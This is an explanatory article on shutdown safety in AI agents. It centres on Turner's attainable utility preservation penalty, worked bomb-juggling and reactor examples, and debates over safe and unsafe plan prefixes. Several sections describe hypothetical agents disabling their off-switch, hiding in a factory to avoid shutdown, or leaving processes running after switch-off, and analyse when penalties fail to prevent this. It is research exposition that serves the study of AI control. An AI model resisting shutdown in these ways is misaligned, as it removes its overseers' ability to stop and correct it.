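# Shutdown safety in AI agents: can a penalised agent be switched off cleanly, and must its ongoing processes stop too?

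## What does it mean for an agent to be shutdown safe?

An AI agent is shutdown safe if switching it off partway through a plan does not cause the unfinished plan to have a large effect on the world. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed this property in September 2018, in a list of requirements for penalties that discourage agents from changing the world more than their tasks need. Later that month, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner raised the concern that switching off an agent might not stop machines, programs or other agents that it had started and that could run without it.

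### Why anyone would penalise impact

An agent here means a system that picks one action after another to score well on a goal, which its designers give it as a numerical reward. A plan is a sequence of actions. Researchers usually let the agent choose a null action, which means doing nothing, and compare its other possible actions with that one. An off-switch is any means people have of disabling the agent, such as a button, a command or a plug in the wall. After a null action the agent can still act on its next turn, which it cannot do once disabled.

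The argument for penalising impact starts from the likelihood that the agent's goal is wrong. Turner tested agents in small grid worlds, including one where the agent should reach a goal square without breaking a vase. If the reward depends only on reaching the square, breaking the vase doesn't reduce it, so the agent has no reason to go around. A broken vase is a minor loss, but a far more capable agent with a similar omission in its reward could destroy something irreplaceable, and designers cannot list in advance everything they would hate to lose.

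One remedy would be for the agent to learn what people value. Turner objects in *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays published from 2019 to early 2020, that a safeguard is meant for cases where the main method has failed. If designers add a safeguard because they doubt they have taught an agent human values correctly, but the safeguard relies on the values the agent learned, then any failure in the teaching will also make the safeguard fail.

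Impact measures are an attempt to avoid that dependence. An impact measure scores how much an agent's actions change the world, whatever the agent's goal, so that designers can subtract the score from the reward. A penalised agent is one that maximises its reward minus this penalty. Its goal may be as wrong as before, but the penalty is meant to make it do, in Turner's words, "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things".

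Proposals differ on what counts as change. Early ones penalised irreversible or large-scale changes to the environment, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of goals, whether it raises or lowers that ability. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps AUP's basic idea but adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent operates, which yields formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

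### Turner's definition and the two reasons for it

Shutdown safety first appeared in *Impact Measure Desiderata*, a list of sixteen desired properties of impact measures. Some concern the measure's form. For example, it should work with any goal and should not depend on human values. Others, including shutdown safety, concern the behaviour that the measure produces. A measure is shutdown safe if it penalises "plans which would be high impact should the agent be disabled mid-execution". Turner repeated this wording in *Towards a New Impact Measure*.

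Strictly speaking, shutdown safety is a property of the impact measure. An agent is shutdown safe in a derived sense, because the penalty steers it away from plans that would do great harm if someone interrupted them. The penalty doesn't rule these plans out, and whether an agent will ever choose one depends on how heavily the designers weight impact against reward.

A little notation shows how much the definition demands. Let a plan consist of the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, let ∅ be the null action, and let I be the impact score of a sequence of actions. Suppose people will tolerate a score of up to B. The finished plan has low impact if

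I(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≤ B.

Shutdown safety requires something else, namely that for every step k before the last,

I(a₁, …, aₖ, ∅, …, ∅) ≤ B.

A plan of a hundred steps has ninety-nine points at which someone might interrupt it, and so has to meet ninety-nine conditions of this second sort. Meeting the first condition guarantees none of them. (Writing ∅ for the missing steps treats a disabled agent as if it were merely idle. Turner thought the two similar enough as far as the agent's influence on the outside world goes.)

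Turner's example is a juggler of bombs. A good juggler catches every bomb and sets them all down again, so almost nothing in the world has changed by the end of the routine. A rule that scores only finished plans would therefore rate the performance as low impact. But if someone removes the juggler after the third throw, the bombs land on the floor. Turner asked, rhetorically, whether anyone would want to call this low impact provided the juggler is good. The low score depends entirely on what the juggler does next, so a shutdown-safe measure has to penalise the throw whether or not the juggler would go on to catch the bomb.

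Turner gave two reasons for wanting the property. One is that people may want to stop the agent midway. They are most likely to want this when they have noticed something wrong, which is also when they have least reason to trust the rest of the plan. If the plan is harmless only when complete, they must either let an agent they suspect finish it or cause the damage by stopping it, so the off-switch gives them little protection.

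The other reason applies even if nobody ever shuts the agent down. A plan that has low impact only if the agent completes it is more likely to go wrong when a single step turns out differently from what the agent expected. Power cuts, crashes and lost connections can also interrupt the agent.

However, fragility and shutdown are less closely linked than they first seem. Shutdown is the harsher test in one respect, because an agent whose step has failed is still running and can try to recover, while a disabled agent cannot. But a failed step can also do more harm than a missing one, as when a juggler throws a bomb into the audience instead of just stopping. A measure that passes all ninety-nine conditions above may still not handle botched steps, only missing ones.

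### Four properties that are easily confused

People who ask whether an agent can be stopped safely may have any of four things in mind:

- The agent is *shutdownable*: it lets people switch it off, and does not work to prevent or cause this.
- The agent is *shutdown safe*: its half-finished plan does no great harm.
- Its *ongoing operations halt*: the machines, programs and sub-agents that it set going stop when it does.
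- Its *effects are undone*: the world returns to how it was, or to how it would have been without the agent.

An agent can be shutdownable without being shutdown safe, and it can be shutdown safe even if the processes it started keep running. Suppose a family hires a cook and asks the cook to go home halfway through making dinner. A cook who leaves at once, but with a pan of oil over a high flame, is shutdownable but not shutdown safe, because the oil catches fire. A more careful cook has put a stew in a slow cooker and started the dishwasher. This cook can leave at any moment without harming anyone, so the arrangement is shutdown safe, but the stew keeps simmering and the dishwasher finishes its cycle. If the family also turns off the power at the mains, those processes stop too, though this doesn't undo earlier work such as chopping the onions and half cooking the meat.

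The four also don't form a hierarchy in which each includes the ones below it. A cook who refuses to leave may still keep a safe kitchen. Switching off the mains to stop the dishwasher also stops the freezer, so halting everything can do harm that letting things run would not. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, makes the same point about machinery. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, and because the steps stop immediately, pressing it without cause can injure riders. Process plants are even harder to stop, and Perez treats them as a separate type, in which shutdown has to follow a sequence.

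Most research on shutdown concerns only whether the agent is shutdownable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares the main definitions. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues framed the problem broadly as building "corrigible" agents, which tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system as it evolves. Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 definition requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it, and requires compliance only in particular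 circumstances. An agent could satisfy any of these definitions and still leave a dangerous process running after it shuts down, such as oil heating on a flame.

Tests also tend to cover only whether an agent halts. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests. It inserts a shutdown request into the middle of a task, gives the agent a way to check that the request comes from an authorised operator, and records whether the agent halts or carries on. A good result is evidence that the agent is shutdownable, but finding out whether it is shutdown safe would also require examining the unfinished task.

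Legislation tends to combine these properties. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This means both that the switch must work and that the aftermath must be harmless. Perez objects that such requirements seldom specify what a safe state is, and points out that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Of forty governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding rules on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption or what it must preserve.

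In *Reframing Impact*, Turner gave a different kind of reason for not relying on shutdownability alone. An agent might accept every correction people offer and still move so quickly that its early actions leave them unable to correct it. By the time anyone tries to switch it off, the agent may already have caused damage or started something that will.

### The question Turner left open

Turner's sixteen requirements cover the four properties unevenly. The corrigibility requirement, that the measure should never make the agent less willing to accept correction and deactivation, corresponds roughly to being shutdownable. Shutdown safety has its own requirement. Turner treats undoing effects mainly as a danger, because a measure that rewards an agent for restoring the world can produce absurd behaviour. In the standard example, an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt,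 then puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed, as it would have been if the agent had not acted.

No entry requires ongoing operations to halt. The closest one is that a measure should penalise creating high-impact successors as heavily as high-impact behaviour by the agent itself. This requirement concerns a successor's impact, so a successor with modest effects could run for years and still satisfy it.

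Turner noticed the gap when assessing AUP against the list in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Turner gave shutdown safety a tick, which in the key could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". But in the open questions at the end, Turner wrote that although AUP appears to meet this requirement, "its extant operations don't necessarily shut down when the agent does". Turner then asked whether this is "a problem in practice", and whether one should expect an impact measure to take care of it.

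The gap is already present in Turner's model of shutdown, which changes only the agent's inputs. Once someone deactivates the agent, the environment returns an empty record to it from then on, and the agent can no longer score on any goal. The rest of the world carries on, including anything the agent put there. For example, an agent tasked with making paperclips might set up a small press that turns out a few each hour. Switching off the agent ends its planning but leaves the press running. If the press does little harm, the agent was shutdown safe by Turner's definition.

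Turner's two questions can have different answers. Someone might think leftover processes are a serious practical problem but that an impact measure is the wrong tool for it, and prefer to require directly that every plan be abortable, so that one instruction winds up everything it has started. Someone else might think the problem is small precisely because an impact measure already limits what the leftover processes can do. The word "expect" matters here because an impact measure scores the size of changes, which is separate from whether a process has stopped.

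### Turner's later view of the list

Turner no longer endorses the list as a way of grading impact measures, and now refers readers to *Reframing Impact* instead. Turner replaced the sixteen entries with three properties, based on a suggestion by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. A good measure should be easy to specify, assign high impact to catastrophes, and assign low impact to reasonable plans.

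The old list had no requirement about reasonable plans. When the 2018 proposal was discussed on LessWrong, a reader told Turner that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet every requirement except that the measure capture a natural concept. Utilities in Turner's model run from 0 to 1, so a penalty of 1.01 on every action other than doing nothing outweighs any possible gain, and the agent never acts. Such an agent is shutdown safe because it has no half-finished plans, but it is also useless.

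Turner later regretted how the 2018 post had explained the idea and restated the argument in terms of power. Agents with badly chosen goals have reason to harm people mostly because doing so makes them more able to achieve those goals, so designers should penalise an agent for gaining that ability. The newer scheme doesn't list shutdown safety separately. However, Turner's two reasons for it never depended on the scorecard, and a measure that placed bomb juggling among the nearby, reasonable plans would still be a poor guide to which plans risk catastrophe.

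## Why would an agent with an impact penalty be safe to switch off?

AUP penalises each action according to what would follow if the agent took that action and then did nothing. Turner thought a disabled agent would affect the world much as an idle one does. If so, the penalty for each step of a plan already covers the harm of stopping there, and people can halt the agent at any point without more impact than they agreed to tolerate. The argument depends on the 2018 formula's waiting period before measurement, which some later versions of AUP leave out.

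### How AUP measures impact

Turner defined impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip barely affects what else an agent could do. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up nearly everything, so the agent could achieve hardly any other goal. Gaining money or computing power also counts as impact, because it makes many goals easier to achieve.

A safety measure should ultimately protect people's ability to achieve their goals, but that ability is complicated to calculate, so Turner used the agent's own ability as a proxy. The proxy works when an event that changes what the agent could do also changes what people could do, as a fire in a shared workshop would.

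Let u be a goal, expressed as a function that scores a sequence of actions and observations between 0 and 1. The attainable utility of u after an action a₀ is the best expected score over the following m steps:

Qᵤ(a₀) = E[ max over a₁ of E[ max over a₂ of … E[ u(a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₘ, oₘ) ] ] ]

Here oᵢ is what the agent observes after action aᵢ, and each E averages over the observations that the agent's world model predicts. The result is the score the agent could expect if it took a₀ and then pursued u as well as possible, whether or not it intends to pursue u. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner compared utility to the money someone has, and attainable utility to the extra money they could make within a year if they acted optimally.

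The one-step penalty compares attainable utility straight after the action with attainable utility straight after the null action:

One-step penalty(a) = Σ wᵤ · |Qᵤ(a) − Qᵤ(∅)|

The sum runs over a set of goals, and the weights wᵤ make it a kind of average. In the full 2018 proposal, the set contains every goal that a computer program could score, and simpler goals get more weight. Turner's small worked examples use three or four goals with equal weights.

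The long-term penalty adds a wait. The agent imagines taking the action, doing nothing for the rest of the plan, and only then measuring what it could achieve. Turner illustrated this with a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down:

- For opening the door, the penalty compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and doing nothing for two.
- For walking, it compares opening the door and doing nothing for two steps with opening the door, walking, and doing nothing for one.
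- For sitting down, it compares opening the door, walking, and doing nothing for one step with the completed plan.

To write this compactly, let Vᵤ(k) be the attainable utility of u at the end of the plan if the agent carries out only the first k actions and then stays idle. The long-term penalty for action k is

Long-term penalty(aₖ) = Σ wᵤ · |Vᵤ(k) − Vᵤ(k − 1)|

Turner suggested computing both the one-step and long-term penalties and applying the larger. The long-term penalty captures delayed effects, such as a fire that starts slowly, but it can miss temporary ones. For example, if an agent gave itself extra abilities that wore off before the plan ended, the long-term penalty would be zero, but the one-step penalty would count the gain. The larger penalty could still miss some impact that the smaller one counts, so Turner also suggested halving the agent's impact budget.

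### The unit and the budget

These penalties are bare numbers, and designers need some way to decide how large a number to allow. Turner proposed building a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The one-step penalty for sending the signal becomes the unit of impact, called ImpactUnit. Designers then choose a budget N, the number of such units they will tolerate, and the agent ranks plans by

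u(plan) − Σ Penalty(aₖ) / (N × ImpactUnit)

where u is now the agent's own goal.

An agent could weaken its penalty by making the reference action more disruptive, which would enlarge ImpactUnit. To prevent this, Turner adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to have this effect. No plan can gain enough to offset a penalty above 1, so the agent never chooses such an action, or a plan whose penalties add up to more than N × ImpactUnit.

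In one of Turner's examples, an agent can knock over a bucket and paint the square beside it, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its goal is a painted square. The penalty covers four equally weighted goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Painting rules out the unpainted square, so it changes one goal in four by 1 and has a penalty of 0.25. Entering the closet rules out painting and being outside, so its penalty is 0.5. With a budget of one unit and a unit of 0.5, each penalty is divided by 0.5, which gives 0.5 for painting and 1 for entering the closet. The agent paints because painting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while entering the closet scores 0 − 1 = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

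The agent also has to keep a record of past penalties, since an agent that planned afresh at every step could use up its penalty budget repeatedly. Suppose pressing a button incurs a penalty of 0.1 and is expected to gain 0.5, but the button keeps failing. Without a record of past penalties, the agent would keep pressing it. Turner's final formula therefore subtracts past penalties from every plan except doing nothing. The record resets at the end of a long period called an epoch, which in Turner's example lasts a hundred years. Plans run to the end of the epoch, so in the full proposal the long-term penalty also measures attainable utility at that point.

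### Why stopping partway should stay within the budget

Turner argues that shutting the agent down should not cause more impact than the agent's allotment. The long-term penalty refers to a world where the agent acts and then "does nothing for quite some time", and standby and shutdown seem alike in how much the agent influences the outside world.

The door plan shows why this might work. If someone switches off the agent just after it opens the door, the door stays open and the agent goes nowhere. The agent has already examined that outcome, because opening the door and then doing nothing is one side of the first comparison. It is also one side of the second, so each comparison begins where the last one ended.

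The chain yields a bound. Suppose someone halts the agent after step k, and suppose a disabled agent is equivalent to an idle one. The impact of the unfinished plan is then its distance from a world in which the agent never acted:

I(a₁, …, aₖ, ∅, …, ∅) = Σ wᵤ · |Vᵤ(k) − Vᵤ(0)|

A direct route is never longer than a route with stops along the way, so this distance cannot exceed the sum of the long-term penalties for steps 1 to k. Those penalties are part of the plan's total, which the agent keeps within N × ImpactUnit. So for every k,

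I(a₁, …, aₖ, ∅, …, ∅) ≤ N × ImpactUnit

For a plan of a hundred steps, this satisfies all ninety-nine conditions for shutdown safety, with N × ImpactUnit as the tolerated score B. Using the larger of the two penalties can only tighten the bound. Turner did not write out this derivation, and it is exact only if the agent can predict events with certainty and the unit stays fixed. Under uncertainty, the bound applies at best to the impact the agent expects.

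The bound also relies on the agent being unable to reduce its accumulated penalty by undoing its earlier effects. Turner proved that no later action can lower the total, because every term in it is an absolute value and so cannot be negative. For example, a juggler who throws a bomb is still penalised for the throw after catching it.

### Three ways to charge for a thrown bomb

A two-step plan shows how much the waiting matters. An agent throws a bomb at step 1 and must catch it at step 2, or it explodes. The penalty covers one goal, with an attainable utility of 0.9 if the bomb doesn't explode and 0 if it does.

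Suppose first that designers calculate the penalty only for the completed plan. The agent throws the bomb, catches it and ends with an attainable utility of 0.9, the same as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is 0. Interrupting the agent while the bomb was in the air would cut attainable utility from 0.9 to 0, but, as with the juggler, the penalty doesn't account for this.

The long-term penalty compares throwing the bomb and then doing nothing, which ends in an explosion, with doing nothing at all. The penalty for the throw is therefore 0.9, equal to the loss that an interruption would cause. The catch adds another 0.9, because it raises attainable utility from 0 to 0.9 compared with letting the bomb fall. The whole plan has a penalty of 1.8, so if the total budget is 0.5, as in the painting example, the agent never throws.

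If designers raise the budget to 2, the plan fits within it, and the agent may choose the plan when the reward is high enough. An interruption would then cause a loss of 0.9, which is still within the budget, so Turner's guarantee holds even though the bomb goes off. The guarantee therefore rules out an explosion only if designers set the budget below the explosion's impact.

The one-step penalty gives a worse result. Right after the throw, the agent could still catch the bomb, so its attainable utility is 0.9, the same as if it had not thrown it, and the throw incurs no penalty. At step 2, catching the bomb keeps attainable utility at 0.9, while doing nothing drops it to 0, so the agent is penalised 0.9 for the catch. If someone disables the agent after the throw, the bomb explodes and the agent has received no penalty for throwing it.

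The one-step penalty can also lead to harm when nobody interferes. Throwing the bomb and catching it incurs a total penalty of 0.9, but throwing it and letting it fall incurs none, since the null action is never penalised. If the explosion doesn't hinder the agent's own goal, the penalty pushes the agent towards letting the bomb fall. The long-term penalty is also higher for catching the bomb than for letting it fall, at 1.8 against 0.9, but by then the agent has already been penalised for the throw.

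### What the argument assumes

Turner said only that standby and shutdown "seem" alike in their effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) defined the null action as having the same effect as the agent being turned off for that time step. This is easy to arrange in a simulated grid but takes some care in a physical machine. A robot arm on standby may use its motors to hold up a heavy load, which drops if the power goes. If the designers' null action means "keep still", the lift will wrongly count as safe to interrupt under the long-term penalty. The designers could instead define the null action as a loss of power, and the agent would then have to predict the fall.

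The bound also measures distance from a world where the agent never acts, and that world may itself be terrible. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. More seriously, if people hand over control while the car is moving, a crash after switch-off has zero measured impact, because the car would also have crashed if the agent had never acted. The agent satisfies the bound even though nobody can safely switch it off. If the agent had pulled out of a parking space itself, the long-term penalty for that first move would include the crash, and the agent might refuse to drive at all.

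Every quantity in the formulas comes from the agent's own model, so an agent that mistakes a live bomb for a dummy predicts no explosion and applies no penalty for throwing it. Turner thought it unlikely that inaccurate models would allow great harm in practice, because an agent with a terrible model would struggle to have a large effect unless its designers placed it near the means to do so. This argument is reasonable for an incompetent agent, but less persuasive for one that understands most of the world well and is wrong about a single fact on which its current plan depends. People also tend to switch an agent off when something has gone wrong, so the plans they interrupt will include a disproportionate number of miscalculated ones.

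A further assumption is that people nearby would react to a silent agent as they would to one they had just switched off. The agent's forecast of what happens if it goes silent includes their reactions, which may differ in the two cases. Suppose an agent is halfway through rerouting a town's water supply. If it goes silent, the operators may assume that it is monitoring the pipes and leave the valves alone. If they have switched it off, they know that someone has to finish the job by hand, so the forecast exaggerates the harm, which is an error on the safe side. But operators who switch off an agent in alarm might also cut the power to the building and stop a pump that the forecast assumed would keep running.

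Finally, the harm has to affect the goals that the penalty covers. The bomb example has one goal, which the explosion ruins. If there were ten equally weighted goals and the explosion affected only one, the penalty for the throw would be 0.09 instead of 0.9. Scaling the penalty by a paperclip's impact helps, because that impact should be tiny too, but the choice of goals still matters.

Turner later said that introducing AUP over all utility functions had been a mistake, in a comment on Barnett's (2019) *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, which explained AUP in terms of a diverse set of goals. Turner preferred to penalise changes in the agent's power, and gave the example of an agent that makes paperclips while being penalised for becoming more or less able to make them. This narrower penalty is less suited to shutdown safety, because a half-finished plan that destroys a museum may not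 affect the agent's ability to make paperclips. The agent would still be penalised if it expected people to respond by shutting it down, since it could then no longer make paperclips, but only if it expected them to find out.

### Which versions of the penalty the argument covers

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave AUP a simpler form, built on Q-values. A Q-value, as the podcast AXRP (2021) explains it, measures how well an agent can achieve its goal if it takes a given action in a given state. If s is the current state and Qᵢ gives the Q-values for the i-th goal on a short list, the agent's reward R becomes

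R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The first sum is the one-step penalty with a finite list of goals. The second sum, which replaces the paperclip device, is the agent's total ability to achieve the listed goals if it does nothing at this step. Designers can instead scale the penalty by that of some mild action. The weight λ replaces the budget, and the three researchers suggest reading it loosely as the designers' belief about how wrong the reward might be.

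This formula doesn't involve waiting, so Turner's argument for shutdown safety doesn't apply to it. The new scaling can make the bomb example worse. Suppose the explosion leaves an attainable utility of 0.01 instead of 0, to avoid dividing by zero. Throwing still incurs no penalty. Catching changes attainable utility by 0.89, which the formula divides by 0.01 to get 89. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the agent would lose about 60 points of reward for catching the bomb, while completing a task earns 1.

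Turner and colleagues recognised that the formula penalises delayed effects too little, and they gave an example involving shutdown. An agent will be switched off permanently unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps. The penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve one goal, staying on. Disabling the switch at the first step lets the agent stay on for good, a change of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor for future reward. At the paper's default γ of 0.996, that is 250. But the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second.

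The 2019 paper's remedy was to restore the waiting through rollouts, which are simulated continuations of an action. In its experiments, planning agents with perfect models of their small worlds predicted what they could achieve after taking an action and then doing nothing until time step 9. The simpler agents, which learned by trial and error, failed the off-switch test because their one-step formula left out this waiting. The shutdown argument therefore applies to only some of the agents called AUP in the paper.

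Krakovna and colleagues dealt with delay differently. Their own measure, relative reachability, charges an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise be. They pointed out that Turner's method compares the two imagined futures at a single moment and so misses anything that happens later. They compare the futures at every moment instead, with less weight on later ones:

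RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the state just after the action, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing from then on. V can measure how easily the agent could reach some other state, as in relative reachability, or how well it could achieve a goal, as in AUP. The penalty for an action is the difference between this rollout value and the rollout value if the agent had done nothing at that step.

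With γ at 0.99 and attainable utility as V, the thrown bomb contributes 0.9 while it is in the air and 0 from then on, so its rollout value is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Without the throw, the value is 0.9. The penalty for the throw is therefore 0.891, close to the long-term penalty. Relative reachability counts only decreases, so the catch carries no penalty because it raises the value. In this example, a decrease-only penalty penalises the dangerous throw without giving the agent a reason to avoid the catch.

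Krakovna and colleagues used these rollouts only with the baseline of what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. With their simpler baseline, a world in which the agent never acted, the penalty covers only the current state, so a bomb in mid-air that the agent could still catch adds nothing to the penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the most recent version, also leaves out the waiting. It uses the one-step form of AUP, which compares the Q-values of an action with those of a baseline action, and allows designers to replace the Q-values with other scoring functions. Designers could write one that rates a bomb in mid-air as dangerous, but they would have to think of that danger themselves.

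| Version | When it compares the two futures | Charge for the throw | Does the standby argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, 2018 | At the end of the plan and straight after the action, charging the larger difference | 0.9 | Yes |
| AUP, 2019 formula | Straight after the action | 0 | No |
| AUP, 2019 planning agents | After waiting until time step 9 | 0.9 | Yes, for effects that appear by then |
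| Inaction rollouts | At every later moment, with declining weight | 0.891 | Yes, with distant effects discounted |
| AUP, 2026 restatement | Straight after the action | 0 | No |

The charges in the table are before scaling, and those for the 2019 and 2026 versions ignore discounting.

### Why the penalty also discourages disabling the off-switch

A plan that is safe to interrupt is of little use if the agent prevents the interruption. Turner argued that AUP also discourages the agent from doing this. If the agent expects people to switch it off, it expects doing nothing to reduce its attainable utility to 0 for every goal. Escaping would restore its ability to pursue nearly any goal, and AUP would penalise that very large change.

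Turner worked through a case with three squares in a row and three goals, each to stand in a different square. The agent assigns a 95 per cent probability to a person trying to shut it off. In those cases, disabling the switch raises all three attainable utilities from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 0.95. With a budget of one unit and a unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which is more than the agent could gain from any goal. The penalty applies to departures in either direction from what the agent expects to happen, so the agent is also penalised for shutting itself off. Doing so gives up the 5 per cent of cases in which it would have stayed on, but the scaled penalty is only 0.1.

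Turner's Theorem 3 states the general condition. Suppose avoiding shutdown is the action that would best serve the agent's goal, and let U be the additional utility, after penalties, that the agent expects to gain if nobody disables it. The agent will leave its off-switch alone whenever

U < Penalty(avoiding shutdown) / (N × ImpactUnit)

No goal scores above 1, so a right-hand side greater than 1 is enough for every agent. Turner expected this to hold almost always when designers set the budget conservatively.

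In the three-square example, a budget of four units cuts the scaled penalty for disabling the switch from 1.9 to 0.475, and an agent with much to gain from staying on could disable it anyway. The penalty also depends on how likely the agent thinks shutdown is. If it puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, the penalty is 0.002. That still outweighs the benefit of survival, which is at most 0.001 because shutdown is so unlikely. But if the switch happened to block the shortest route to the goal, even a small saving in time could be worth more than 0.002. If the agent then sees a person preparing to use the switch, its forecast changes and the penalty rises to about 1.9 again.

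This protection requires AUP to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explained that, under a decrease-only penalty, an agent facing shutdown could hide in a factory without penalty, just as it could catch the bomb without penalty, because hiding leaves it better able to achieve its goals than shutdown would. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising changes in both directions can hold an agent back from making improvements that people want.

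Theorem 3 applies to anything that might disable the agent, including a flat battery. An agent that expects to run out of power would therefore incur a large penalty for plugging itself in, just as it would for disabling an off switch. This makes accidental interruptions more common, so there is more need for plans that can survive one.

Unfortunately, the rule that gives an agent zero attainable utility once it is off also shrinks the penalty for a dangerous half-finished plan as shutdown becomes more likely. Suppose the bomb-throwing agent believes that, whatever it does, there is a 95 per cent chance that people will have switched it off by the time the long-term penalty measures attainable utility. If it is off by then, its attainable utility is zero whether or not the bomb explodes. Only the other 5 per cent of cases add to the penalty, so the penalty for the throw is 0.045 instead of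 0.9.

Turner added a special rule for an agent that is certain it will be off by the end of the epoch. Every long-term penalty is then zero, including the one for the reference action, so the rule adds a penalty of 1.01 to every action except doing nothing, and the agent stays idle. The rule doesn't apply if the agent is only 95 per cent certain. The unit might also shrink, which would offset some of the discount, but Turner calculates it from the one-step penalty, so the unit and the long-term penalties need not shrink together. Few agents could count on still running at the end of a hundred-year epoch, and Turner acknowledged that extending the epoch without limit would probably reduce the long-term impact of the reference action to zero.

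Designers could prevent this reduction in the penalty by having the agent assume, when it calculates the penalty, that nobody will switch it off. The penalty for the throw would then be 0.9 again. But disabling the off-switch would carry no penalty, because the agent would assume there was no shutdown to avoid. To keep both protections, designers would have to calculate the penalty with and without that assumption and apply the larger result. Turner did not propose this, and ended the 2018 essay by saying "I do not claim that AUP is presently AGI-safe", meaning safe for an artificial general intelligence.

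## Which useful plans does shutdown safety rule out?

A shutdown-safe penalty discourages any plan that would do great harm if interrupted partway, even if the completed plan would do none. Many ordinary tasks are like this. For example, a surgeon who leaves after the first incision does far more damage than one who never starts or one who finishes. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner recalled an early prediction that AUP agents would not commit to plans in which a lapse would have a high impact, even if the full plan would not. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued with Turner that this was a flaw when the proposal appeared in 2018.

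### Safe plans with unsafe beginnings

One of Filan's examples was driving on a highway. Competent driving leaves the world much as it was, but a moving car needs constant steering, so an agent that suddenly did nothing would crash. As with the car pulling out of a parking space, the long-term penalty counts the crash against the agent as soon as it joins the highway. Each later turn of the wheel adds almost no penalty, since it only postpones the crash by a moment. Pulling off safely incurs the full penalty again, as catching the bomb did, because it changes the outcome from a crash to no crash. An agent whose budget is smaller than the impact of a crash will therefore never join the highway.

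Another example was building a nuclear reactor, where an agent could add the safety features before or after building the dangerous parts. The finished power station is the same either way, but AUP gives a much larger penalty if the dangerous parts come first, because an agent that stopped halfway would leave an unprotected reactor. Filan called this difference "whacky and dangerous".

Filan also imagined someone who wants to create an intelligent species to live on a single new planet. Left alone, the species would spread to many other planets and do a lot of damage, but a stern talk would persuade it to stay where it was. Filan thought this person should create the species and give it the talk, but AUP would penalise creating it for everything the species would do without the talk. Filan concluded that "sometimes there are safe plans with unsafe prefixes and that's fine", where a prefix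 is the first part of a plan.

Filan later included a version of the reactor in a collection of puzzles, *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, and credited it to Adam Gleave, a fellow graduate student. In this version, the agent has already built most of the station. The station will soon start up, and it will emit dangerous radiation unless the agent adds the safety features. Filan thought the agent should obviously add them. An agent that didn't would also fail to prevent other harm from its past actions if it learned of the harm only after acting.

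In the first version of the reactor example, the agent is deciding whether to start a plan that would be dangerous to interrupt, and shutdown safety is a reason not to start. In the second, the agent has already started and can only become safe to switch off by finishing. Shutdown safety therefore gives no reason to discourage finishing, but AUP penalises it anyway.

### Turner's replies

Turner held that a low-impact agent's plan should have low impact at every step as well as overall. The agent should judge each step from the present moment, without counting on later steps to offset its effects, because deciding which effects to offset requires judgements about what people value. Turner asked how an impact measure could separate the effects to offset from the rest without such judgements. Filan didn't know, and was becoming more pessimistic about whether any sensible impact measure was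 possible.

But Filan also didn't see how Turner's principle followed from the reasons for wanting low-impact AI. Filan wanted a penalty to stop agents from doing something crazy in pursuit of a badly specified goal, and driving competently to the shops isn't crazy. Both thought this was the crux. The unsafe beginnings in all three of Filan's cases violate the principle, so it is a reason to accept losing these plans, not a way to recover them.

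Turner also argued that avoiding unsafe beginnings makes safety depend less on the accuracy of the agent's model. This argument is most persuasive for the new species, because creating it safely requires the agent to be right that a talk will restrain an entire civilisation, and if the agent is wrong, nobody can undo its creation. It also has some force for the reactor, because a builder who installs the containment first may discover a fault in it before there is anything to contain. It is weakest for the highway, where a competent driver can usually predict the next few seconds accurately.

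A third reply was that the agent can usually reach the same goal in another way. For example, it could build the reactor's safety features first, as sensible engineers would prefer anyway. However, this might conflict with "intent verification", another safeguard Turner proposed, which is meant to stop agents from gaming the penalty. In its simplest form, it heavily penalises any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable. If designers reward the agent only for generating electricity, installing containment around an empty space may not bring it closer to that goal, in which case the agent could not build the containment first.

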